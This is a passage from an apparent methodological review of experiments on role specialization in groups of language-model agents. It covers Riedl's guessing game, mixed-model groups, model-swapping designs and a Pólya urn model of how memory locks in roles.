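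Researchers should report the control in bits, because the index I / H(T) can hide the effect of interaction. If solo agents pick jobs at random and then keep them, as in the null model described earlier, the pseudo-groups average 0.96 bits. Real groups that always fill all three jobs score 1.585 bits, so interaction adds 0.62 bits. The index, however, is 1 in both cases whenever it is defined.

Solo agents and group members should also take the same number of actions, so that chance inflates both scores equally. Ten solo runs for each of three agents can be combined into 1,000 pseudo-groups, but the margin of error has to reflect that these all come from the same 30 runs.

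Workload is harder to match. As in the solo tests described earlier, an agent working alone may do every job, which exaggerates the contribution of interaction. Besides adding an idle partner, researchers can give each solo agent only a third of the work.

### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl varied the prompts while keeping the contact between agents constant. In the main version of his guessing game, ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. If all ten reason alike, they make the same guess, and the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 73, they guess 7 and learn that 70 is too low, then guess 8 and learn that 80 is too high, and can go on like this until the game ends. To reach 73, some have to guess differently from the others, for example three at 8 and seven at 7. Riedl's simulated agents that followed a fixed binary search,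 always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, could solve the game only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 percent, as we would expect if random differences help break the deadlock. For the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents at temperature 1 in each of three conditions.

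- In the plain condition, the agents received the rules, their own past guesses with the feedback, and advice to start with a binary search.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a paragraph about a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- In the third condition, each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about the others. Beyond asking what the others might guess, it asked agents to consider what roles the others might be playing, gave "guessing higher or lower" as examples, and asked them to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

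In the third condition, Riedl's prompt named two roles and asked the agents to complement one another, so their complementary guessing is partly a result of following instructions. This wording is much more specific than the usual description of the condition as a prompt to think about others.

#### The test for stable differences

Riedl converts each guess into its deviation from an equal share. With a target of 73 and ten agents, the share is 7.3, so a guess of 9 is a deviation of +1.7. For each group, he then compares three statistical models of the deviations y:

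m₀: y = β₀ + u_time + ε

m₁: y = β₀ + u_time + u_agent + ε

m₂: the same as m₁, plus a separate trend over time for each agent

u_time captures rises and falls that the whole group shares in a round, u_agent is one agent's constant tendency to guess high or low, and ε is the remaining variation. If m₁ fits significantly better than m₀, some agents consistently guess higher than others. If m₂ fits better than m₁, the agents' guesses also change at different rates. Riedl counts a group as differentiated when either comparison gives a p-value below 0.05, so up to about 10 percent of undifferentiated groups could pass by chance, rather than 5 percent.

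Among the GPT-4.1 groups, personas increased differentiation and the added instruction increased it further. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other base models.

| Base model | Solved: plain | Solved: persona | Solved: persona and instruction | Differentiated: plain | Differentiated: persona | Differentiated: persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
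| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Personas raised the share of differentiated groups in all four models, by 5 to 13 percentage points. With about 100 groups per condition, a gap of this size in a single model is only suggestive, but the agreement across models makes a real effect likely. More surprisingly, 64 to 89 percent of the plain groups passed the test, although their agents had identical prompts and the same base model. Riedl attributes this differentiation to random noise and temporary drift.

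Each agent's record of its own guesses is a likely mechanism. An agent that happens to guess 6 while the others guess 8 sees that 6 in its next prompt and continues from there. The statistical model treats successive deviations as independent once it has accounted for an agent's average and trend, so a few rounds of inertia can look like a lasting tendency. Chance differences can persist this way without personas or reasoning about other agents.

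Differentiation is also a poor indicator of success. Groups of the smallest Llama model were differentiated in 86 percent of plain games but solved 11 percent of them. For the GPT-4.1 groups, success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

The Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about what the others were doing, so Riedl added a line to their prompt asking them to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. Agents that repeat their guesses will look more consistent, which may help explain why Qwen3 has the highest rates of differentiation in all three conditions.

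#### The two shuffles and what they found

Riedl uses two kinds of shuffle to test whether a group's pattern depends on who guesses what or on when they guess it. Each game is a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. The row shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the round's total but destroys any lasting difference between agents. The column shuffle keeps the agents' identities but disrupts the timing of their guesses.

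Suppose A guesses 6, 7, 6, 7 and B guesses 8, 7, 8, 7, so their guesses add up to 14 in every round. In the main text, Riedl describes shifting each agent's guesses in time. Shifting B's guesses by one round relative to A's changes the totals to 13, 15, 13, 15, so the agents no longer compensate for each other. In the appendix, he describes reordering blocks of rounds for all agents at once, which keeps every total at 14 and disrupts only patterns that span several rounds. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to check the published code to see which version each result used.

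Riedl then asks whether the agents' guesses fit together. For every three agents, he calculates the mutual information between their current guesses and the group's error in the next round,

I₃ = I((X_i, X_j, X_k); V_next)

and subtracts the typical value from shuffled data. The result was about zero, a sign of little coordinated alignment, in plain groups (p = 0.97) and persona groups (p = 0.85), and clearly positive only with the instruction to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). A third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already revealed, which Riedl interprets as agents aligning with the same group feedback instead of forming a more complex arrangement.

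Riedl's other measures are less consistent. One looks for synergy, which is information about the future that two agents' guesses give only in combination. Synergy was significant in 37 percent of plain groups and 44 percent of persona groups, but in only 18 percent of groups with the added instruction. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two, the result depended on the null model. Only the groups with the instruction showed significant synergy when he compared the groups with simulated binary searchers, but they were the only ones that did not when he only removed linear trends.

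Riedl also did not run some conditions of the crossed design: groups in which all ten agents had the same persona, groups with the instruction but no personas, and agents without contact. He found no detectable effect on success or synergy from which of his 20 personas were present or how diverse they were, and he concludes that having personas matters more than who they describe. Giving all the agents in a group the same persona would test that directly.

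The existing data could also show whether personas determine roles. Each group drew ten of the 20 personas, so each persona appears in about 100 groups per condition. If the agent with the engineer persona guesses low in nearly all of its groups, the persona determines the role. If it guesses low in some groups and high in others, the persona only helps the agents differ from one another.

An ordinary pseudo-group is impossible in this game, because an agent alone has no group total to react to. But researchers could replay the feedback from a finished game to ten new agents, each running alone. These agents would receive the same signals as a real group but could not influence them. Any complementarity among them would come from the prompts and the common signal, so real groups would have to show more than this before researchers could attribute the excess to interaction.

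### How people play the same game

The game comes from psychology. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, tested 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games with targets between 51 and 100, and a game ended after 15 rounds if the group had not solved it. In half the games the students learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and in the other half they also learned by how much.

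Groups of two or three needed 6.8 rounds on average with directional feedback, and groups of ten or more needed 12. In the large groups, some students kept adjusting their guesses while others left theirs unchanged. Several told the experimenters they had stopped reacting near the goal because they assumed someone else would. Large groups solved the game faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted.

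Such roles fit the definition used here better than a tendency to guess high does, because adjusting and holding still are different jobs. But the evidence for them is limited. There were only four large groups, and the differences between members grew significantly over successive games only when the students received numeric feedback, not when they received directional feedback, as Riedl's agents did.

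The students also sat in the same room, where they could see how many others were playing, and had ten games in which to learn. Riedl's agents did not know the size of their group and played only once. The experiments therefore do not show whether people or agents are better at dividing this task.

Roberts and Goldstone simulated players that choose a random step size and reduce it only when the feedback switches between too high and too low. These players did not reason about anyone else, yet they needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for the students in directional games. This simple rule therefore matches the students' average speed, but the result does not establish that it produces the same roles.

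*The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless argues that roles emerge when each member adapts its behavior to complement what it expects the others to do. The paper's framework also includes communication, adaptation to feedback, planning at several levels, and a tendency to avoid what others do. *Doing Your Own Thing, Together* (Goldstone, 2025) reports that players in several such games became consistent in their own behavior and different from one another.

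Compensating for what others are expected to do can also hurt a group. In each large group, at least one student expected the others to overreact and moved the opposite way to offset it. Roberts and Goldstone calculate that the groups would have finished sooner without this. Riedl's third condition encouraged similar reasoning, and it lowered success by 4 to 13 points in three of the four additional models, compared with personas alone.

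### What copies do when nobody assigns the work

Unlike the agents in Riedl's game, which cannot read one another's guesses, those in *Beyond Division of Labor* could read everything earlier agents had written. This study also removed assigned roles instead of adding personas. In the version with roles, three copies of one model took turns in a fixed order on competition mathematics problems, as Planner, Executor and Reviewer. In the version without roles, each received the same text, "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work", along with the problem, the shared history, its position in the order and a closing request.

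As reported earlier, the share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 0.120 to at least 0.846. Most of this increase comes from one position. The ranges below cover the three base models.

| Position | Gives a final answer, with role clauses | Gives a final answer, without |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0–18% | 89–98% |
| Executor | 91–100% | 95–99% |
| Reviewer | 49–82% | 96–100% |

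The division of labor depended on an instruction that forbade the Planner to state an answer. Without it, the first agent solved the whole problem and the next one solved it again. For the two of three models with complete logs, the first two agents' messages shared many more numbers than when roles were assigned. Evidently, reading a finished solution was not enough to make the Executor do something else.

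Roles also did not improve the first answer a team submitted. On gemma-4, 80.2 percent of first answers were correct with or without roles. On Llama 3.3, the figures were 30.8 percent with roles and 31.6 without, and on gpt-oss they were 71.3 with and 76.3 without. We would expect this of copies with the same abilities.

This is good evidence that copies of one model will not necessarily divide work merely because they share a goal and can read each other's messages. But the closing request for every agent's best answer favored duplication, because it is nearly an instruction to solve the whole problem. A cleaner experiment would vary the request and the role clauses separately.

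The problems were also short enough for one agent to handle. A single gemma-4 agent with the same limit on calls solved 86.9 percent of them, compared with 84.6 percent for the team with roles, although the single-agent runs came from an earlier experiment. There was so little background to read that no agent saved much by leaving a job to another agent, and each had to take its turn whether or not it had anything to add. A week-long fundraiser has separate jobs, more background and no fixed order, and we can't tell from this study what copies without assigned roles would do there.

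Deleting the clauses also changed how often teams submitted answers. The Reviewer decided when to submit, and with role prompts it often withheld an answer, so the team received less feedback from the grader. In a follow-up on gemma-4, the experimenters kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round. Teams whose first answer was wrong then found the right one in 61.3 percent of cases, up from 19.8 percent. Much of the loss with role prompts therefore came from the Reviewer's control over submission, and comparing only final scores could lead a researcher to conclude that specialization hurts.

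### Hidden assignment

Prompts can also lead agents into roles without naming those roles. In a group of copies of the same model, "agent A" consists of a name, a place in the order, a persona, a set of tools and a record of what it has done so far. Any of these can influence which role it takes.

An agent named Scout may lean toward exploring, and one named Ada toward programming, because of what the training text associates with those names. *Beyond Division of Labor* cites earlier work in which role labels failed to produce specialization, and its own results suggest that explicit prohibitions have a much stronger effect. But a slight preference could be enough to produce specialization when the agents' own notes or messages amplify it.

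Speaking order matters most when agents can read one another's output. The first agent to speak has nothing to respond to, so it often proposes a plan, and the last agent often checks the result. The pseudo-group control cannot detect this order effect, because the agent in the first position has no one to direct when it runs alone. Its solo runs look like every other agent's, so a researcher using the control would attribute the whole effect to interaction. Interaction did produce the roles, but the experimenter's speaking order determined which agent took each one.

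Examples in a goal prompt can suggest jobs to the agents. "Raise money, for example through social media posts or emails to donors" suggests two, as does Riedl's "guessing higher or lower". Project Sid's goal prompt narrowed the choice by ruling out an occupation. Researchers can test for this influence by replacing the examples and checking whether the jobs in the log change with them. If "phone calls" replaces "posts" and a phone specialist appears, the experimenters supplied the list of jobs, even if the agents decided who took each one.

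Researchers can control for names and speaking order by assigning both at random, independently of each other, in every run. If the fundraiser runs 30 times with three agents and three jobs, and position makes no difference, the first speaker should write the posts in about 10 runs. The first speaker would write them in 20 or more runs by chance in only about one in 5,000 such experiments. A strong link between jobs and names or positions shows that the setup assigned the jobs. If the jobs follow neither and still differ from run to run, chance or interaction could explain the differences, and the pseudo-groups can separate the two.

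Researchers should also avoid numbering agents where they can, since "agent 1" may suggest a leader. Random letters are better.

### Whether any prompt is neutral

A defender of a report like Project Sid's can argue that comparing its prompt with "no prompt" proves nothing because an agent always needs some prompt, and it is true that no baseline is neutral. An agent without a persona still has the habits that its developer trained into the base model. Riedl's plain prompt recommended one strategy to every agent, the version without roles in *Beyond Division of Labor* asked every agent for an answer, and both wordings pushed the agents toward behaving alike. An empty prompt also has effects, since it made El Kandoussi's seven different models as alike as copies of one model.

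No experiment can show what agents would do without the influence of a prompt. A researcher can say that agents specialize more under one wording than under another, but has no basis for treating either result as the agents' natural behavior. "Spontaneous" can therefore mean only that the designers did not assign the roles.

However, the reply is not enough to defend a claim about interaction. The pseudo-group control uses the same prompt wording for agents that work alone and agents that work together, so any effect the prompt has on both cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The difference is therefore informative even if neither prompt is neutral.

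The subtraction doesn't show whether the difference depends on the prompt's wording. In the invented example, contact added 0.10 bits without personas and 0.45 with different ones, and both figures would be correct. Researchers can test for this by writing several prompts that a reasonable designer might have used, running real groups and pseudo-groups under each, and reporting all the differences. If contact adds about 0.4 bits under four of five wordings and nothing under the fifth, the fifth prompt is probably the best clue to the cause. If it adds 0.4 bits only under the published wording, the specialization is largely due to that prompt, whatever the agents wrote to one another.

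## Separating differences between base models from interaction

The pseudo-group control measures how much division of labor arises without contact, but it does not identify the source. In a group that mixes base models, differences between the models are an obvious candidate. Suppose the three fundraisers A, B and C run on models X, Y and Z respectively, and A writes the posts in every run. This could be because of A's persona, accounts or place in the speaking order, or because X would write posts whichever agent it runs. The log is not enough to separate these explanations, because every action by A is also an action by X, so counting tasks by agent gives the same totals as counting them by model.

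Here, an agent's seat means everything about it except its base model, including its name, persona, accounts, speaking position and notes.

### How a model ends up with a job

A model may get a job because it is good at it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, built a system that sorts questions by ability among three small models, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Each agent has a queue, and software decides whether agent i answers a question or passes it to agent j by calculating

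R = B_i − B_j + V(q_j − q_i)

where B is the number of questions of that type an agent has waiting or in progress, q is its past success rate on them, and V sets how much ability counts. The question moves if R is above 1.

Working alone, Qwen solved 66.4 percent of MATH benchmark problems, Llama 52.9 percent and Mistral 6.4 percent. If the success rates in the formula were similar to these, then at V = 80 the gap between Mistral and Qwen would offset 80 × 0.60 = 48 waiting problems, so Mistral would pass its problems to Qwen until Qwen's queue was about 47 longer. The three agents gave roughly equal shares of the final answers at V = 0, but at V = 80 Qwen gave about 99 percent of them on MATH and 64 percent on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. MATH accuracy rose from 44.3 to 73.6 percent.

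A formula and a few success rates were therefore enough to distribute the work very unequally, without any agent choosing a job. Qwen was the best of the three models on every benchmark, so it got most of the work on all of them, which is closer to concentration than to division of labor. On MATH, the mixed group solved only three more of the 140 problems than three copies of Qwen did under the same system.

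A model may prefer a job without being better at it. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, ran teams of three in a survival game where agents mine, craft, fight and trade. Teams of GPT-5.4 copies made 48.9 trades and revived fallen teammates 3.4 times per evaluation, while teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro copies made 29.3 trades and 6.9 revivals. A GPT-5.4 agent that trades the most in a mixed team might look like the team's trader, even though it would trade as much in a team of its own copies.

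Some models end up in a role because they fail at the others. Kim and colleagues found that the small Qwen 3 models passed at most 5.6 percent of tasks, mainly because they made invalid tool calls and overfilled their contexts. In the fundraiser, an agent that kept failing to call the email tool could spend the week commenting on other agents' drafts, and a reader might call it the strategist. Fixing the tool's input format and rerunning the group would show whether the agent still took that role.

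Unreliable service can have a similar effect. In El Kandoussi's groups, hosting-provider errors limited Kimi K2 to between 1 and 10 messages per run instead of 11. It also had one of the more distinctive conversational profiles, with many short replies and comments on the discussion itself. An agent that misses half a discussion may have little to add except an acknowledgment, though the study does not test this.

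Solo trials can separate a model's ability, measured by its success at an assigned job, from its inclination, measured by which job it picks when it has a choice. Researchers can see failed calls and missing messages only if the log includes records of them, and they often delete those records as noise.

### El Kandoussi's mixed groups

El Kandoussi's study of April 2026 directly compares mixed groups with groups of copies. It covers 208 runs in 12 series and 13,786 messages. In most series the agents planned a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and three months to build it. The baseline group had seven working models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 32B. An eighth, DeepSeek R1, was broken by design. The hosting platform had withdrawn it, so every call to it returned a decommissioning notice, which went to the whole group. The two-line prompt gave the agents neutral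 nicknames, such as Agent-A.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each coded every message for five behaviors, and a label counted only if both assigned it:

- sending fewer than 15 words with no substance
- commenting on the conversation itself
- assigning a task to another agent by name
- naming at least two specific technologies
- agreeing with another agent by name

The two coders' agreement averaged κ = 0.78, counting a sixth label for responses to the broken agent. A person who coded 609 of the messages agreed with Gemini at κ = 0.73.

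An agent's profile is the share of its messages that show each behavior, and the study compares profiles by cosine similarity. Suppose one agent assigns tasks in 30 percent of its messages and agrees in 10 percent, and another does the reverse. Their similarity is (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.6, close to the average for the mixed groups.

| Group | Runs | Average similarity | Compared with the baseline |
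|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: different models, neutral nicknames | 21 | 0.56 | |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 0.85 | p < 0.00001 |
| Different models under their real names | 21 | 0.77 | p = 0.001 |
| Different models, no list of the other agents | 15 | 0.56 | p = 1.0 |
| Different models, no nickname of their own | 15 | 0.68 | p = 0.40 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 15 | 0.89 | p < 0.001 |

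All five behaviors also varied significantly between the baseline agents, with short replies and agreement varying most. El Kandoussi concludes that differentiation needs both different models and a little social context, and that two lines of prompt provide enough context.

The ablations support that conclusion only weakly. Removing the list of agents changed nothing. Removing the agent's own nickname raised similarity by 0.12, and with 15 runs a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance. An agent can still infer from either line alone that it is one of several, and only the empty prompt removes that information. Agents may be responding to the knowledge that there is a group, rather than to a name or a list.

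The effect of real names points to a weakness in the similarity measure. With names such as GPT-OSS 120B in the prompt, all the agents mentioned more technologies and did less assigning and agreeing. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of each agent's behaviors, not how often they occur. If one agent names technologies in 40 percent of its messages and another in 10 percent, and neither does much else, their similarity is close to 1. Agents that stop addressing one another will therefore look alike even if one names technologies four times as often. The empty prompt may have raised similarity in the same way.

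### Problems with the interaction reading

The labels describe only how agents talk. No agent built the app or spent the budget, so none could have an enacted role. An agent that assigns a task to a colleague is at least doing something like management. But an agent that assigns the same task in every message, to colleagues who never carry it out, would get the same label.

In the isolated runs, four of the five behaviors fell to exactly zero. Assigning tasks and agreeing both need a colleague, and a lone agent has little use for short acknowledgments. Only naming technologies is as easy to do alone, and it fell from 39 percent of messages to 4 percent. This drop is a real effect of interaction, but perhaps an uninteresting one, because an agent with nobody to answer may state its plan once and then have nothing to add. An agent that named technologies in only one of 11 messages would have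 a rate of 9 percent.

A behavior that disappears when a model works alone can still be a property of that model. For example, some models may assign tasks in any group they join. Running each model in a group of its own copies tests for this. If copies of Maverick constantly assign tasks and copies of Qwen rarely do, the difference between them in a mixed group comes mostly from the models rather than their interaction.

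El Kandoussi ran copies of only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which he chose because it was neither the largest nor the smallest. The similarity of its copies is weak evidence about copies of the other six models, since in Riedl's guessing game some models' same-model groups became differentiated more often than others'. The Llama groups also had eight working agents, whereas the mixed groups had a broken one, so some of the mixed groups' variety could be a reaction to DeepSeek's notices.

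The difference between mixed groups and copies remained without Kimi K2, which had a faulty connection. Similarity was then 0.55 for mixed groups and still 0.85 for copies, although the effect size fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

The responses to the broken agent are the study's best evidence of interaction, because copies of one model working apart could not produce them. There were 166, spread over nine of the 12 series. The other three series were the isolated runs, the empty prompt, and the copies, which had no broken agent. But the broken agent announced its failure in the chat, so the others were answering a message and did not have to notice its silence. The rate also depended heavily on the setup, at about 0.6 per run in the baseline, 2.4 with real names, and 3.5 when only the speaking order changed. The study does not explain the last increase. Perhaps it matters which model speaks straight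 after the notice, in which case speaking order affects who takes over the work.

El Kandoussi acknowledges that he did not measure the quality of the plans, but he still advises designers to mix as many kinds of model as they can. Tessera and colleagues, however, compared six mixed teams with the average of the same three models in same-model teams. All six mixed teams scored lower on tasks that required coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though five scored slightly higher on ordinary survival tasks. Six teams in one game are thin evidence, but more variety in conversation evidently need not improve teamwork.

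### Whether the strongest model takes the lead

If agents sorted themselves into roles by ability, the strongest model should end up leading, or at least receive the hardest work. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Teams of four agents with no assigned roles discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams combined Anthropic and OpenAI models with different strengths. The paper's main result is that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their best member, even when they know who that is.

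The figures are less dramatic than they seem because the "best member" changes from question to question, so each team is compared with one that always finds a member with the right answer if there is one. The 6.3 and 41.1 percent also come from teams that had no information about who the expert was. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Strongest single model | Team | Team that knows the expert on each question | Ideal choice of member |
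|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Without a hint, the teams did about as well as their strongest model on four benchmarks and much worse on the fifth. With a hint for each question, they beat that model on four, although the hint reveals some information about which members are right. The teams mostly failed to use what their weaker members knew.

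In three exercises from organizational psychology, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the expert information and told the others who had it. In the transcripts, the others often proposed a middle position instead of deferring, and the expert sometimes compromised too. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more made significantly larger errors (r = 0.55 and 0.69). The expertise came from text in the context rather than a better base model, and telling the others who had it was not enough to make the expert the leader.

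Pairs seem to behave differently. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a model deferred 77.9 percent of the time to a more capable partner and 44.1 percent of the time to an equally capable one. When the two models were identical but labels gave one higher status, the deference rate was 59.2 percent, so a label alone had a bit less than half the effect of a real difference in capability. A weaker model may defer because its partner's arguments are better, and deferring to one partner is easier than deferring to three who disagree. Deferring on an answer also differs from handing over a job. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* suggests, with its threshold for self-organization, that capability may matter in other ways, but there is little sign so far that the strongest model in a mixed group reliably takes the lead.

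### Predicting the roles before the run

If roles come from differences between the base models, a researcher should be able to predict them from how each model performs alone. Suppose solo tests give these invented success rates.

| Model | Posts | Emails | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every model is best at posts, so if each does what it does best, all three write posts. If X chooses first and the others fill the remaining jobs as well as they can, X writes posts, Y emails and Z the page, for an average of 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9 successful jobs. The best arrangement averages 2.1 by giving the emails to X, the page to Z and the posts to Y, which has the comparative advantage in posts.

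These three predictions separate explanations that are easy to confuse when looking at the log of a single run. If all three agents write posts, that would suggest they acted on ability or inclination without coordinating. The best arrangement would be hard to reach unless the agents knew something about one another's strengths. If the agents fill all three jobs but the models have no bearing on who takes which, each of the six possible arrangements should appear in about a sixth of the runs. The researcher has to write the predictions down before the group starts, since some story about a model's strengths will fit almost any outcome afterwards.

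*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) chooses teams from profiles of single models. It combines each model's quality with how often the models make the same errors and how far their outputs diverge. It aims for a more accurate joint answer, so it does not predict what each model will do.

Solo profiles may also miss skills that matter only when agents work together. On the hardest setting in Tessera and colleagues' game, teams of GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 percent on ordinary tasks and 4.2 percent on coordination, whereas teams of the much smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 5.9 and 9.5 percent. A profile based only on ordinary tasks would wrongly rank GPT-5.4 as the better teammate. The solo tests should therefore include some work with a partner, such as a scripted one that always behaves the same way.

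### Exchanging models between seats

A more direct test is to move the models between roles and see whether the behavior moves with them. Kim and colleagues did this with assigned roles, placing three models in the Planner, Executor and Verifier roles in all 27 possible ways and running each team 75 times. The Verifier's tendency to approve failing work clearly depended on the model. GPT-5.4 mini approved 36 percent of the failing work it judged, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60 percent and Gemini 3 Flash approved 77 percent. The ranking of whole teams was much less stable, with a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.28 between repetitions of the experiment, so showing that one particular mixture is best would take far more than 75 runs per team.

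Which model takes which seat can also matter. Tessera and colleagues tested a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two sizes of Gemma, each in a seat that the game made better at fighting, foraging or mining. With Gemini as the fighter, the team scored 5.0 percent on coordination. After they rotated all three models so that Gemini was the miner, the team scored 8.6 percent.

*ExRole* (2026) applied the same idea to speaking order. It extracts roles from recorded team runs and assigns them to agents. It varied speaking order and role assignment independently, on questions that require several facts. Giving a predictor an agent's role reduced its error in predicting the agent's next action by about 19 percent, even when the predictor already had the agent's identity and the stage of the task. The roles therefore carried information beyond which agent was acting and when it spoke.

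In all three studies, the experimenters assigned the roles. No published experiment appears to have let agents choose their own jobs and then swapped the models partway through. The model replacements in the AI Village come closest, but they had no controls.

In the fundraiser, the researchers could let each agent take 100 actions, swap the models behind A and B while leaving everything else in place, including the notes, and then let each agent take another 100 actions. The numbers are invented.

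| Seat | First half: posts, emails, page | Second half: posts, emails, page |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 10, 10 (model X) | 20, 70, 10 (model Y) |
| B | 10, 80, 10 (model Y) | 70, 20, 10 (model X) |
| C | 10, 10, 80 (model Z) | 15, 15, 70 (model Z) |

The overlap measure from the section on indices shows that the job followed the model here. Model X's two halves overlap by 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9, and so do model Y's. Seat A's two halves overlap by only 0.4, and so do seat B's. C's two halves also overlap by 0.9, so X and Y changed no more than an agent that kept its model and seat.

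Mutual information leads to the same conclusion and shows what the exchange adds. For A and B in the first half, it is 0.447 bits whether the table's rows are seats or models, because the rows are identical. For both halves together, it is 0.315 bits for models and 0.008 bits for seats.

Exchanging the models in one group is not enough, because the interruption itself could have made the agents choose jobs again, and they might have swapped by chance. Some groups should therefore get a sham exchange, in which A and B are stopped and restarted on the same models. If the job were equally likely to stay with the seat or follow the model, it would follow the model in at least nine of ten real exchanges only about 1 percent of the time.

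The decision rule is to ask whether the job follows the model or the seat.

| After the exchange | Likely source of the role | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Each job moves with its model | The model's ability, inclination or failures | The same model in two seats |
| Each job stays in its seat | Accounts, persona, speaking position or notes | The exchange again with empty notes |
| Agents take new jobs, with few duplicates | Interaction | Agents in separate copies of the environment |
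| Agents take new jobs, with as many duplicates as random choice gives | Chance | More runs, to confirm the duplicates |

Even when a job follows a model from seat to seat, it may depend on the other agents. X may write posts only because Y gets to the emails first, whichever seats they are in. Putting X in both A and B, with Z still in C, tests this. If both copies write posts, X has a strong inclination to write them even when another agent does too. If one copy regularly takes the emails, X can do either job, and something other than the model determines which one it does. Of the 27 ways to put three models in three seats, 18 have exactly two copies of one model, so a full design like Kim and colleagues' includes this test many times.

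Notes complicate the exchange most. If model Y takes over seat A and finds a note that A runs the social media account, Y may write posts for that reason alone, and the seat will seem to determine the job. If the notes move with the models, the model will seem to determine it instead. The researchers therefore need three versions of the exchange, in which the notes stay in the seat, move with the model, or are empty. If the job goes wherever the notes go, neither the base model nor the rest of the seat explains it.

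## Memory and the locking-in of roles

Identical agents that cannot see one another can still settle into different jobs, because lock-in needs only an early accident and a memory that records it. Suppose A happens to start with a post and saves a note that it opened a Reddit account. A now has a login and a plan for posting, so it posts again, and the second note makes a third post even more likely. If B happened to start with an email, its notes make it more likely to keep emailing. Simulated ants specialized in the same way when doing a task lowered their threshold for doing it again, though their record was a number rather than text.

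The loop depends on agents repeating what they read about themselves, and there is evidence that they do. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry, cites research in which agents tended to replicate past experiences that resembled their current task. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar directly. One model worked through the early part of a series of connected shopping, travel or search tasks, and a different model then received its complete history. With its own history, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B did. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger one's history. These are working habits, not roles, but the text alone shifted them, since no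 weights changed.

### The urn model

Pólya's urn is a mathematical model of this kind of feedback. In our version, each agent starts with one note about posts and one about emails. At each step, it draws one of its notes at random, does that job, and adds another note about the same job. An agent with *a* notes about posts and *b* notes about emails therefore writes a post next with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*).

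The agent is equally likely to post or send an email first. If it posts, it has two notes about posts and one about emails, so it posts again with probability 2/3. The probability of two posts is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of two emails is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. An agent that kept no notes would do one of each half the time.

After n jobs, any particular sequence with k posts has probability k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of k posts in total is 1 / (n + 1) for every k. After 100 jobs, an agent is as likely to have written 3 posts as 50 or 97. In the long run, each agent's share of posts settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

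Two identical agents that never interact will therefore end up with shares that differ by a third on average, and by more than half in a quarter of pairs. In a large group of such agents, the index I / H(T) approaches 0.28. About 20 percent of the agents would spend more than nine tenths of their time on one job, so this rule produces lasting differences but few full specialists.

Early jobs have the most effect on an agent's eventual share. The standard deviation of that share is 0.29 before the first job, 0.12 once the agent has nine notes about posts and three about emails, and 0.04 after 100 jobs in the same proportion.

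The result also depends on how strongly the agent responds to its notes and on how many it keeps.

| How the agents use notes | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Choose in proportion to the number of notes | Any share of posts is equally likely |
| Choose in proportion to the square of that number | One job takes over completely, and 54 percent of agents never leave the job they did first |
| Choose in proportion to its square root | Every agent ends up splitting its time equally |
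| Start with ten notes about each job | Shares cluster around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.11 |
| Keep only ten notes, discarding an old one at random for each new one | One job takes over completely, after about 65 jobs on average if the agent starts with five notes of each kind |
| Draw from one shared list of unsigned notes | All agents end up with the same share, so they do not divide the work |

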